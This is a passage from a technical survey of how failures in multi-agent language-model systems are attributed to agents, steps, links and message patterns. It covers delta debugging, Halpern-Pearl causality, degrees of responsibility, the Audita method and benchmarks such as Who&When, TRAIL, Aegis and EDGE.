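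For n corrections, ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022). In a monotone system, a single pass is enough. It tests all the corrections together, then tries removing each one once.

| Search over 33 steps | Tests | Runs, at three per test |
|---|---|---|
| Each correction alone | 33 | 99 |
| Every pair | 528 | 1,584 |
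| Every group of three | 5,456 | 16,368 |
| ddmin, worst case | 1,188 | 3,564 |
| Single pass, monotone system | 34 | 102 |

The single pass takes little compute, but it returns only one minimal repair set. In the jointly caused revenue failure, it would return either the Researcher's correction or the Analyst's, depending on which it tests for removal first.

Finding all the minimal repair sets requires a different method. In 1987 Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, developed a logic for diagnosing devices with several faulty parts, which also applies to monotone agent systems. If a group of corrections fails to fix the run, every successful repair must include at least one correction outside that group. Each failed test therefore adds a requirement, and the candidates are the smallest combinations that meet all the requirements so far.

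In the accumulation case, correcting only the first of the five summaries fails, so a successful repair must include at least one of the other four. Correcting each of the other summaries alone also fails, which gives five such requirements in total. Any two summaries meet all five, so pairs are the next candidates to test.

Agent traces are harder to search than program inputs because corrections can interfere with each other. After an edit at step 5, the agents may act differently and never reach the situation that a correction prepared for step 20 was meant to fix. A developer could instead turn that correction into a standing instruction, such as "always use the official exchange rate", but this changes the agent's behaviour throughout the run, so it no longer tests a single step.

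Classical delta debugging also assumes that the same test always gives the same result, but reruns of a multi-agent system can vary randomly. Among 528 useless pairs, about 7 would pass the two-out-of-three rule by chance if unedited reruns succeeded 6.9% of the time, and about 99 would pass at 27.7%. A developer would have to retest the apparent repairs with more runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* proposes versions of the algorithm that allow for such variation.

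Testing only a shortlist of suspected steps makes the search practical. Four steps give four single corrections and six pairs, or 30 runs in total, but the search then misses any repair that requires changing another step. Wang and colleagues instead shorten the trace itself by replaying selected steps and checking whether the same software tests fail. The median failed trace shrank from 129 steps to 8, which reduces the number of pairs from 8,256 to 28.

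However, shortening a trace this way can hide errors that a search for pairs is meant to find. If either of two mistakes is enough to cause the failure, the trace still fails after one is removed. Requiring the shortened trace to fail exactly the same tests as the original helps somewhat, because two bugs often break different tests, but it doesn't help when both mistakes break the same test. It also doesn't help with an omission, which has no step to keep.

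## Giving every participant a degree of responsibility

A search for minimal repair sets can return a long list, such as the ten pairs of corrections for the revenue run with five faulty summaries. A degree of responsibility summarizes such a list by giving each agent or step a number from 0 to 1. The number is 1 if correcting that step alone would have prevented the failure, and it falls as more additional corrections are needed. Chockler and Halpern proposed the measure in *Responsibility and Blame*, extending a formal definition of causation. Du and Chen's system, Audita, applies it to teams of AI agents.

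### When a mistake is an actual cause

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from a standard case of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, which therefore fails the but-for test.

Halpern's solution is to change one fact while keeping others as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

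In symbols, let X be one or more variables, such as the agents' actions, with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and φ both happened.
- There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w prevents φ. The notation for this is [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
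- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty and X is a single event, this is the but-for test. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause, such as a sneeze that happened as someone dropped a lit cigarette.

Earlier versions, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, also allowed W to take values it never had, for instance by supposing that Billy had not thrown. This sometimes gave odd results. In one example, A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, and a prisoner dies because C shoots. Under the original version, A's loading of the gun was a cause of the death. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

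Under the modified definition, the two errors in an overdetermined failure are together the cause, and each is "part of a cause". In joint causation, each error is a cause by itself. The definition therefore distinguishes the two structures, but the NESS test does not.

### Turning causes into numbers

Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 win, any of the six winning voters could change the result by switching, so each has degree 1.

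For the modified definition, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a slightly different formula:

degree of responsibility = 1/k, where k is the smallest possible value of |X| + |W|

Here |X| is the number of events in a cause that includes the given event, and |W| is the number of facts held fixed. An event that is part of no cause has degree 0. Du and Chen prove that W can always be empty in monotone models, so the degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal repair set that contains the step.

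| Variant of the revenue run | Minimal repair sets | Degrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation | {Researcher} and {Analyst} | 1 each | 2 |
| Overdetermination | {Researcher, Analyst} | 1/2 each | 1 |
| Omission | {call the Checker} | 1 for the missing call | 1 |
| Accumulation | Any two of the five summaries | 1/2 each | 2.5 |

As the totals show, degrees of responsibility are not shares and need not add up to 1. In the overdetermined run, the Researcher's degree of 1/2 means that preventing the failure takes one other correction besides the Researcher's, not that the Researcher caused half of the failure.

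Nor do degrees reflect the size of a mistake. In the overdetermined run, the wrong exchange rate distorted the answer more than the wrong year did, but both errors have degree 1/2. Halpern gives an example in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The degrees depend on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish:

| Enough to kill the fish | Company A | Company B |
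|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 0 |
| 50 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At 80 kilograms, B's pollution made no difference, although Halpern notes that the law would typically still want to treat B as a contributor.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out another limitation, which is that the degree ignores how many groups an event belongs to. Suppose that in the overdetermined revenue run the Checker also has the official exchange rate, but never compares it with the Analyst's. A developer could then repair the run by correcting the Researcher and either the Analyst or the Checker. All three have degree 1/2, even though every repair must include the Researcher. The Shapley value, which averages each participant's contribution over every possible order of corrections, would give the Researcher 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

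The calculation also requires facts that a trace may not contain. In a road-building example based on one from Alechina and colleagues, contractor 2 must do some preparatory work, contractor 1 must then lay cables, and contractor 2 must finally surface the road. Contractor 2 does neither job, so contractor 1 never gets the chance to lay the cables. If contractor 1 would have laid them, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it would not have turned up, the three missing tasks together caused the failure, and contractor 1's degree is 1/3. Nobody can observe which is true, so Alechina and colleagues weight each degree by its probability. If the two cases are equally likely, the result is 1/6.

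Chockler and Halpern call this expected value the degree of blame. In the original version, the probabilities reflect what an agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites research showing that degrees of responsibility roughly match how people allocate responsibility. But by design, the measure excludes an agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, so it does not settle moral questions.

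### How Audita reaches a verdict

Audita is partly a challenge from within the field, because Yiran Chen also co-wrote *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced the single-label format. Audita investigates a failure in four stages:

1. It checks whether each action's effect reached the outcome. Every message in an Audita system lists the earlier messages it relied on, so the program can follow these links and confirm that each effect took place. It discards any action without an unbroken path to the outcome.
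2. It grades the remaining actions. The program searches all combinations for the smallest causes and applies the 1/k formula. Each agent gets the highest degree among its own actions. Required actions that nobody took can have degrees too.
3. It confirms each cause by replay. Audita reruns the system with the proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of failure falls by a set margin.
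4. It considers duty separately. Audita checks which duties each agent had and whether the agent breached them. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent both breached a duty and helped cause the outcome.

The first stage handles preemption. A model that contained only the Analyst's and the Checker's mistakes could not distinguish the preempted revenue run from an overdetermined one, and would give each agent 1/2. A more detailed model doesn't fully solve this, because the degree can still depend on the formula. If the model of the bottle records whose rock hit it, Suzy's degree is 1 under the original formula but 1/2 under the later one, where the fact held fixed also counts towards k. Audita avoids the problem by discarding the Analyst's action before it calculates any degrees.

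In its simulated accidents, Audita tests a command by deleting it rather than correcting it, so even a correct message can be a cause. The table applies this test to the preempted revenue run, where the outcome is the user receiving a wrong number. It assumes the agents have a declared duty to use the official exchange rate.

| Agent | Effect reached the user? | Degree | Breached the duty? | Verdict |
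|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes, the Checker converted its 500 million | 1 | No | Involved but not culpable |
| Analyst | No, its 400 million went unused | 0 | Yes | In breach but not a cause |
| Checker | Yes, it sent 350 million | 1 | Yes | Culpable |

Under the single-label format, this run received either no label or "Analyst, step 2". Audita's verdict would show a developer that the Checker should be repaired first and that the Analyst also has a fault that could cause problems in later runs.

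Replay is exact only if the developer can hold the models' randomness constant. Otherwise, Audita compares failure rates over repeated runs and allows for chance variation. At a 5% risk of reporting a false cause, its formula requires at least nine reruns each of the original and changed versions, even when the change always prevents the failure. DoVer's three reruns per edit and *ReplayRCA*'s five would be too few to meet this requirement.

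The search is also slow when many actions interact. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding degrees of responsibility is NP-complete even in monotone models, so no known method is fast in every case. Audita took 0.92 seconds with eight candidate actions and 62 seconds with fourteen, so its running time roughly doubled with each added action. At that rate, 33 candidates would take about a year. The method therefore depends on the first stage leaving only a few candidates.

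### Joint causes in the mathematics study

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team that solves school maths problems from GSM8K. A planner sets up the work, three solvers answer in parallel, an aggregator combines their answers under a declared rule, and a verifier checks the result. The researchers built three sets of 480 cases, inserted faults modelled on those seen in other multi-agent systems, and confirmed the labels by replay.

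Du and Chen expected joint causation to be rare when a run had only one inserted fault. Instead, a solver and the aggregator jointly caused 56 of 57 failures in one set, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in the third. They give the range as 95–98%, but 43 of 47 is 91%.

The result is less surprising because declaring the aggregator's duty almost guarantees that it will be a co-cause. Suppose its rule is to take a majority vote, and one solver is wrong. The team then gives a wrong answer only if the aggregator also breaks its rule. Correcting either agent would have prevented the failure, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1.

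Du and Chen offer a similar explanation and reply that a single label discards this information. An earliest-error rule would select only the solver, and the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* would select only the agent that should have caught the error, but a developer could reasonably want to fix both. However, the counts come from one team design with inserted faults. A team whose solvers all made the same mistake could also follow its voting rule perfectly and still fail.

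The study compares methods by responsibility error, which measures how far the reported degrees are from the true ones. Lower is better.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Model judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Testing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answer | 0.170 |
| Audita, not given the correct answer | 0.159 |

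The published figures fit a scale that adjusts each set of degrees to add up to 1, then takes half the total difference between the sets. On that scale, a judge that names one of two equally responsible agents has an error of 0.5 even if it analyzed the run perfectly. The judge's 0.589 is therefore close to the best its format allows. This is fair evidence against naming a single agent, but it shows little about how well models diagnose failures. The adjustment also treats degrees of responsibility as shares of a total, which they are not.

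Audita's lead over Shapley values is smaller, and it depends on the model. The main results used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values did better, with an error of 0.041 compared with 0.111 for Audita.

### Accidents in a simulated factory

To test other causal structures, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility where robots work near people. Five of its structures resemble the variants of the revenue run:

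- Redundancy: two commands were each enough to cause the accident.
- Inert twin: the record contains the same two commands, but a lockout stopped the second from having any effect.
- Preemption: the system halted one dangerous command, and a later command caused the accident.
- Omission: a supervisor failed to order a required halt.
- Chain: one agent introduced a dangerous instruction and others passed it on faithfully.

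| Structure | Audita | Audita without duties | Model judge, whole log at once | One step at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Inert twin | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Preemption | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Omission | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Chain | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
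| Average | 0.000 | 0.367 | 0.303 | 0.433 | 0.452 |

The messages are identical in the inert-twin and redundancy cases, so a judge that reads only the messages must give the same verdict on both. This is why the judge did well on the inert twin and badly on redundancy. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of what physically happened.

Audita's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark's true answers come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so any correct implementation should score perfectly. Du and Chen reply that they calculated the answers with separate code, by rerunning the simulated world without each command. This comparison exposed a bug in an early version of Audita, which dismissed all halt commands, including some that caused accidents through their timing. Such checks are good evidence that Audita calculates degrees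 of responsibility correctly, but they don't show whether those degrees are the right verdict. Researchers could test that by comparing the degrees with the conclusions of independent accident investigators.

Two further tests depend less on the theory. In one, outside events caused all 300 accidents and no agent contributed. Audita never blamed an agent. Model judges blamed one in every run with all three Who&When prompting methods, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Those verdicts are wrong under any sensible account of responsibility.

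The other test used 74 accidents in which a machine started up during maintenance and struck a worker because nobody had ordered a halt. Every command the agents issued complied with their duties. Audita attributed the accidents only to the missing halt. Testing one step at a time always attributed them to the one agent that had acted, and model judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs. The judges did better when the prompt listed the silent supervisor as a candidate, so part of their difficulty was that the agent at fault had left nothing in the log.

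Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents. Omissions were common in these records, but no accident was overdetermined. When an accident involved several failures, all of them were necessary for it to happen. Du and Chen kept the redundancy cases in the benchmark because legal scholars treat them as a hard test, so their inclusion is not evidence that they are common.

### How much depends on the declared duties

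The degrees contribute less to Audita's results than the duties do. Without duties, Audita had the same error in the mathematics study as single-step testing (0.408). Both methods can find a solver and an aggregator that were each needed for a failure, so grading adds nothing there. On CulpaBench, grading improved on single-step testing only in cases of redundancy, and its average error was still higher than the model judge's.

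Degrees alone can also mislead. In the redundancy case, the two planners that issued the dangerous commands have degree 1/2 each. The dispatcher and the robot, which only passed on and carried out what they received, have degree 1, because removing either of their messages would have prevented the accident. Audita flags them as "conduits" and relies on the duty check to clear them. Du and Chen say that the duties are what separate Audita from earlier methods, and they present degrees as an input to judgement.

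The verdict therefore depends on who writes the duties. When the researchers kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duty standard, findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They recommend reporting the standard used for every verdict. This makes the choice visible, whereas a benchmark label can hide an annotator's assumptions about whose job it was to prevent a mistake. But agent teams often have no written duties precise enough for a program to check, and developers who disagree about the duties will still disagree about the verdict.

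Culpability also does not always match what debugging needs to find. In the mathematics study, a solver's duty is to give the answer that its own working leads to. A solver that makes a consistent but mistaken calculation has fulfilled this duty, so Audita does not find it culpable. The study's ground-truth labels follow the same principle, so Audita could do slightly better without access to the correct answers to the problems. With access, it sometimes counted an honest error as a breach of duty.

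An insurer might accept that principle, but a developer would still want to fix the solver. Du and Chen prove that when honest errors are possible, no duty standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. A developer should therefore look at the causal findings as well as the culpable agents. Du and Chen report that one repair chosen with Audita's help prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm in the simulation as a random repair, but they did not compare it with repairs chosen by another attribution method.

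### Silent checkers in the Who&When logs

Du and Chen also looked for neglected duties in the original benchmark, Who&When. In 58.7% of its traces (about 108 of 184), a supervisory agent stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the agent labelled as responsible. Du and Chen identified supervisory agents by role names such as "verifier" or "orchestrator".

Each of these logs could contain a second cause that the label leaves out. Showing this would require evidence that the silent agent had enough information to notice the error, that its duties included speaking up, and that speaking up would have prevented the failure. In the original revenue run, the Checker also stayed silent, but it had no copy of the annual report and did everything its instructions required. The 58.7% is therefore the share of runs worth examining for a second cause and does not measure how often joint causation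 occurred.

Audita cannot settle these cases because nobody can rerun the Who&When logs. A reduced version that uses only the log text identified the labelled agent in 40.8% of them, slightly below the range of 41.3% to 51.1% for model judges using the same model. It identified the exact step in 32.1%, within the judges' range of 25.5% to 33.7%. Considering duties and structure brought no clear gain without replay and when scored against single labels.

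## Attributing failure to links, message patterns and pairs of agents

Like a single label, a degree of responsibility applies to one agent or one step. In the joint-causation version of the revenue example, the Researcher sends "500 million" without a currency and the Analyst assumes euros. Both agents have a degree of 1, but those degrees do not record that the two errors concern the same message. Other formats could record such relations by attributing a failure to a link, a pattern of messages, or the combined effect of two agents' mistakes.

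### Lists of errors with nothing connecting them

The simplest step beyond labeling a single error is to label several. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four software specialists marked the errors in 148 traces. They found 841, an average of 5.68 per trace, and recorded each error's type, its place in the trace, the text that showed it, and whether its impact was low, medium or high. In most of the traces, a manager agent and a search agent answer questions from GAIA. In the rest, a single agent fixes software bugs from the benchmark SWE-Bench, so those traces contain no messages between agents.

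Many of these errors probably had little effect on the outcome. Badly formatted output and ignored instructions make up 42% of them, and annotators rated about 44% of the errors in the broader category that includes these two types as low impact. The annotation format doesn't record whether correcting an error would have changed the outcome or whether one error led to another.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, built a much larger dataset of 9,533 failed runs by inserting errors into successful ones. Each label is a set that pairs every faulty agent with the types of error it made. In this format, the label for the missing-currency run would be:

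{(Researcher, information withholding), (Analyst, failure to ask for clarification)}

These error types come from MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. MAST sorts them into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. Researchers at UC Berkeley derived the taxonomy from just over 150 tasks, then used a language model to apply it to a larger collection, which has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks according to *ToMAS* (2026).

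Some error types in MAST's misalignment group involve only one agent, such as an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, although the group sounds as if it describes links between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to classify failures in its own experiments. Misalignment accounted for 32.3%, but only 9.5% concerned information that an agent withheld, ignored or should have asked for.

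The sets in Aegis also leave out how the errors combined. Kong and colleagues started from runs that succeeded with the agents' randomness turned off, inserted one or more errors, and kept the runs that then failed. The label lists every error they inserted, so a run with two errors gets the same kind of label whether it failed because both were needed, because either was enough, or because of only one of them. Two more runs, each with one of the errors, would distinguish these cases.

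Models struggle to reproduce longer lists even without relations. On Aegis, OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 7.9% for matching agents with their errors. A smaller model that Kong and colleagues trained on the dataset reached 16.6%, although it scored 76.5% for identifying faulty agents without their errors. In the original TRAIL experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at identifying both an error's type and its location, but scored only 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-Bench traces. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

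### How EDGE links one type of error to another

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, use the order of errors in many traces to work out which types lead to others. Their method has four stages:

1. It looks for types of error that occur together in a regular order. For types A and B, it takes the traces that contain both and calculates how often A came first. It also calculates how much more common B is in traces that contain A, which is P(B | A) − P(B | no A). It keeps the link A → B if A usually comes first, B is noticeably more common with A, and at least three traces contain both.
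2. It prunes indirect links. If A leads to B and B leads to C, then A and C will also tend to occur together. EDGE borrows a method from research on how cancers progress, which keeps a link only if it improves the prediction of which errors occur by enough to justify the extra complexity. This reduced 27 links to 13 for TRAIL and 43 to 23 for MAST.
3. It repairs one error to see whether another disappears. A language model rewrites the step where A first appeared, and the run continues from there. One model judge checks that A is gone, and another checks whether B still occurs.
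4. It uses the links to find errors in a trace. A model first reads the trace with the links as guidance and lists the errors it sees. A second prompt then gives it the types of error that tend to follow those, and asks whether the trace contains them too.

Suppose that 10 of 40 traces contain a formatting error and 12 contain a context-handling failure, in which an agent loses track of earlier information. Six traces contain both, and the formatting error comes first in five of them, or 83%. The context-handling failure occurs in 6 of the 10 traces with a formatting error (60%) and in 6 of the 30 without one (20%), a difference of 40 percentage points. The 83% and the 40-point difference exceed EDGE's respective minimums of 55% and 5 points, so the link passes the first stage.

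Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern by making both errors more likely, even if neither caused the other. The repair stage is meant to rule this out. In the experiments, removing formatting errors reduced later context-handling failures.

However, this test has two weaknesses. Every trace used to test a link contained B, so the measured effect is the share of repaired traces in which B disappeared. B might also have disappeared if the model had continued the run without any repair, and the formula does not subtract that chance, whereas Canale and Soulis do subtract it in *ReplayRCA*. The replay also keeps all the original tool results. If the repair corrects a search query, for example, the agent still receives the results of the old query, so the test misses any effect that depends on new results.

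### What the links improve

The table shows percentage scores without and with EDGE for four of the models tested. The "type" columns give F1 scores, and the "type and place" columns require the model to name both correctly.

| Model | GAIA, type | GAIA, type and place | SWE-Bench, type | SWE-Bench, type and place | MAST, type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 → 42.1 | 13.7 → 15.3 | 26.7 → 39.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 | 35.0 → 41.6 |
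| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 → 30.3 | 12.7 → 7.4 | 8.7 → 21.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 40.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 25.8 → 37.2 | 4.6 → 9.5 | 22.1 → 30.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.8 → 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 → 28.3 | 2.5 → 2.0 | 16.7 → 26.5 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 22.9 → 30.0 |

In the main results, EDGE raised the score for error type in seven of the eight model rows on GAIA, all eight on SWE-Bench and seven on MAST. But the best scores for identifying both the type and location of an error were only 15.3% on GAIA and 2.0% on SWE-Bench, where five of the eight rows scored zero. Hou and colleagues explain that the links are based on which types of error occur together, so they help a model recognise the type of error more than its location.

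Several checks suggest that the links are informative. On the GAIA traces, the learned links beat random links for four of five open models. Hou and colleagues also rebuilt the links from 80% of the traces and tested two models on the rest. EDGE improved the type score for both models on both benchmarks, by 1.9 to 12.4 points. Putting the same links into a single prompt did worse than the two-stage method in 14 of 15 comparisons, so the second prompt matters too.

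Part of EDGE's gain on MAST comes from reporting more errors. In seven of the eight rows, it found a larger share of the true errors but also made more wrong yes-or-no decisions overall. A developer who wants to avoid missing problems might accept the extra false alarms, but someone deciding which agent to change would have to sort through them.

### A label on the message itself

EDGE's links join types of error, not agents. "Formatting error → context-handling failure" describes a tendency across many traces, and it can hold within the work of a single agent, as it must in the SWE-Bench traces. An interaction edge is a different kind of link, because it runs from one agent to another and stands for a message that the receiver used. The formats would describe the missing-currency run as follows:

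| Format | Label |
|---|---|
| Single label | Researcher, step 1 |
| List of errors, as in TRAIL | Missing currency at step 1; unchecked assumption at step 2 |
| Agents and error types, as in Aegis | Researcher: information withholding. Analyst: failure to ask for clarification |
| Link between error types, as in EDGE | Information withholding → failure to ask for clarification |
| Interaction edge | Researcher → Analyst, the message "500 million": currency neither stated nor checked |

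Only the label on the interaction edge connects both errors to a particular message. With that label, a developer could look for other messages with the same defect, including those in successful runs. If the Researcher had taken the figure from a report in euros and sent "500 million" without a currency, the Analyst's assumption would have been right and the run would have succeeded. A method applied only to failed runs would miss that message, although a similar one could cause a failure later.

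The edge label still needs another field to show whether one repair is enough. It also describes the overdetermined run less well than labels on two separate steps would. The wrong year travels along the link from the Researcher to the Analyst, but the wrong exchange rate does not come from the Researcher's message.

Annotators need a list of interaction edges before they can label them. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MAScope, a system that extracts such a list from a trace. A language model proposes up to 24 relations, such as one agent controlling another, using its output or giving it feedback. The model must cite a passage from the trace for each relation, and a program rejects relations that the passage does not support. The researchers use these relations to work out how the agents communicate and don't mark any as faulty, but annotators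 could start from the same list.

### Message motifs

A link covers one message, whereas some failures involve a short exchange. A message motif is a small pattern of exchanges that recurs across traces. Two examples are:

- An ignored correction: one agent makes a statement, another corrects it, and the team carries on with the original statement. In a revenue run, the Checker might tell the Analyst that its exchange rate is out of date, and the Analyst might then send the same figure again.
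- An unacknowledged request: one agent asks another for something, gets no reply, and continues as if it had. The Analyst might ask the Researcher which currency the 500 million is in, receive nothing, and assume euros.

The unacknowledged request is a motif that can record some omissions. A missing reply has no step to label, but a program can search for a request that gets no answer before the sender next acts. This works only if the trace contains the request, which it doesn't in the version of the revenue run where nobody calls the Checker.

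Real traces contain both kinds of problem. Liu and colleagues describe a team writing a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares a number, and these passed the next review. In a TRAIL trace, an agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task, so the search agent never received the request and could not have acknowledged it.

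Who&When, TRAIL, Aegis and MAST do not label message patterns directly. MAST has a failure type for ignoring another agent's input, but the label applies to the whole trace and doesn't mark the messages involved. The closest work is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studied 3,211 failed debates in which several agents answered the same question over two or more rounds. Its labels include "correction ignored" and "premature consensus". These labels also apply to whole debates, although each comes with supporting evidence from the trace.

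People can apply such labels fairly consistently. Three annotators each labelled 200 of the debates, and their detailed labels had an average overlap of 0.73, where 1 means identical sets. The automatic labels reached an F1 score of 0.84 against the annotators' agreed labels. Before they saw the taxonomy, the annotators had described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels.

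Finding a motif does not show that it caused the failure. When Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 successful debates, it found at least one in 91.2% of them. Some patterns were much more common in failed debates than in successful ones:

| Pattern | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |

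These differences suggest that whether a team corrects its mistakes matters more than whether it makes them. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a wrong framing that persists to the end produces a wrong answer almost by definition. The model that labelled the successful debates also did not know their outcome, whereas the labels for failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong.

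Pitre and colleagues also looked at which errors followed others. After a premature consensus, agents ignored a correction in 16.5% of debates, 1.62 times the rate in comparable debates. A premature consensus was also somewhat more likely after an ignored correction. The researchers note that these patterns do not establish causation. A direct test would add the missing reply, or make the agent respond to the correction, and rerun the debate several times with and without the change.

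### Communication layout and types of failure

Which patterns occur may depend on which agents can message which others. Liu and colleagues tested this on 851 traces that already had MAST labels and found a strong statistical association between a team's communication layout and its types of failure (p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰).

| Layout | Framework | Traces | Characteristic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent passes work to the next | ChatDev | 256 | Withheld information and ignored input |
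| Hub, where a central agent directs the others | Magentic-One | 165 | Failures to verify the result |
| Shared message pool that agents read from | MetaGPT | 430 | Departures from the specification, inconsistency, and actions that contradict an agent's reasoning |

The explanations are plausible. In a chain, a fact that one agent leaves out may never reach later agents. In a shared pool, later readers may misunderstand what an earlier message was meant to cover. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar cases among agents that estimate probabilities. A team whose members criticised one another abandoned a correct minority view. Another team, arranged in a chain, gave a confident estimate because later agents did not check the evidence from earlier ones.

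However, each layout in the 851 traces comes from a single framework, so the different failures could result from the frameworks' prompts, models or tasks rather than their layouts. Liu and colleagues report the same broad patterns in 408 traces in which they varied the layout within one framework. This supports their explanation, although they created many of those failures by inserting faults.

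They then used the layout to help a model diagnose failures. The score is the average F1 over the 14 MAST types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

| Traces | Model | Trace only | With layout information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 851 MAST traces | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 MAST traces | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 traces with inserted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 961 traces with inserted faults | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

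On the MAST traces, the information roughly doubled the small model's score, bringing it close to the larger model's score from the trace alone. The small model still scored 0.346 when MAScope worked out the layout from the trace, so the developer does not have to supply it.

But along with a description of who talks to whom, the models received data on how often each type of failure had occurred under that layout and a short account of the layout's typical problems. A model could raise its score by reporting common failures more often, without following any messages. Giving the model the overall frequencies but no layout would show how much this matters. The small model gained only 0.017 on the traces with inserted faults, which suggests that much of its larger gain may have been specific to the three original frameworks.

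A developer can use layout information to decide where to look first, but not to attribute a particular failure. Every run of a fixed chain has the same layout, whether it succeeds or fails.

### Measuring how two errors combine

A label for a pair of agents can record whether their errors needed each other. Let F be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For two errors, the interaction term is

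I = F(both errors) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither).

This compares the effect of making both errors with the sum of their separate effects. The table applies it to versions of the revenue example in which a correct action replaces each omitted error. In the preemption row, the first error is the Analyst's wrong rate and the second is the Checker's separate conversion at another wrong rate.

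| Run | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | I | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1/2 each |
| Overdetermination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 each |
| Only the first error matters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Preemption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 each |

In the joint case, neither the missing currency nor the Analyst's assumption causes a failure alone, but the two together do, so I is +1. In the overdetermined case, each error causes a failure alone and adding the other changes nothing, so I is −1. A developer can tell from the sign whether to expect to need one repair or two.

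Shapley values lose this distinction. For two errors, averaging over both orders of adding them gives the first error the value

φ₁ = F(first only) − F(neither) + I/2.

The error's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half of the interaction. This is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 under joint causation and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under overdetermination, so the Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two failures. Degrees of responsibility do, which is relevant to Du and Chen's comparison of Audita with Shapley values.

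Like minimal repair sets, the interaction term cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. It is −1 for both because it depends only on the outcomes of the four runs.

When agents behave randomly, F can be a failure rate. Suppose a team fails in 90% of runs with both errors, 30% with only the first, 20% with only the second and 10% with neither. Then I = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The two errors together raise the failure rate by 50 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. A repair set or a list of causes would not show the size of this extra increase.

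### Evidence that parts of language-model systems interact

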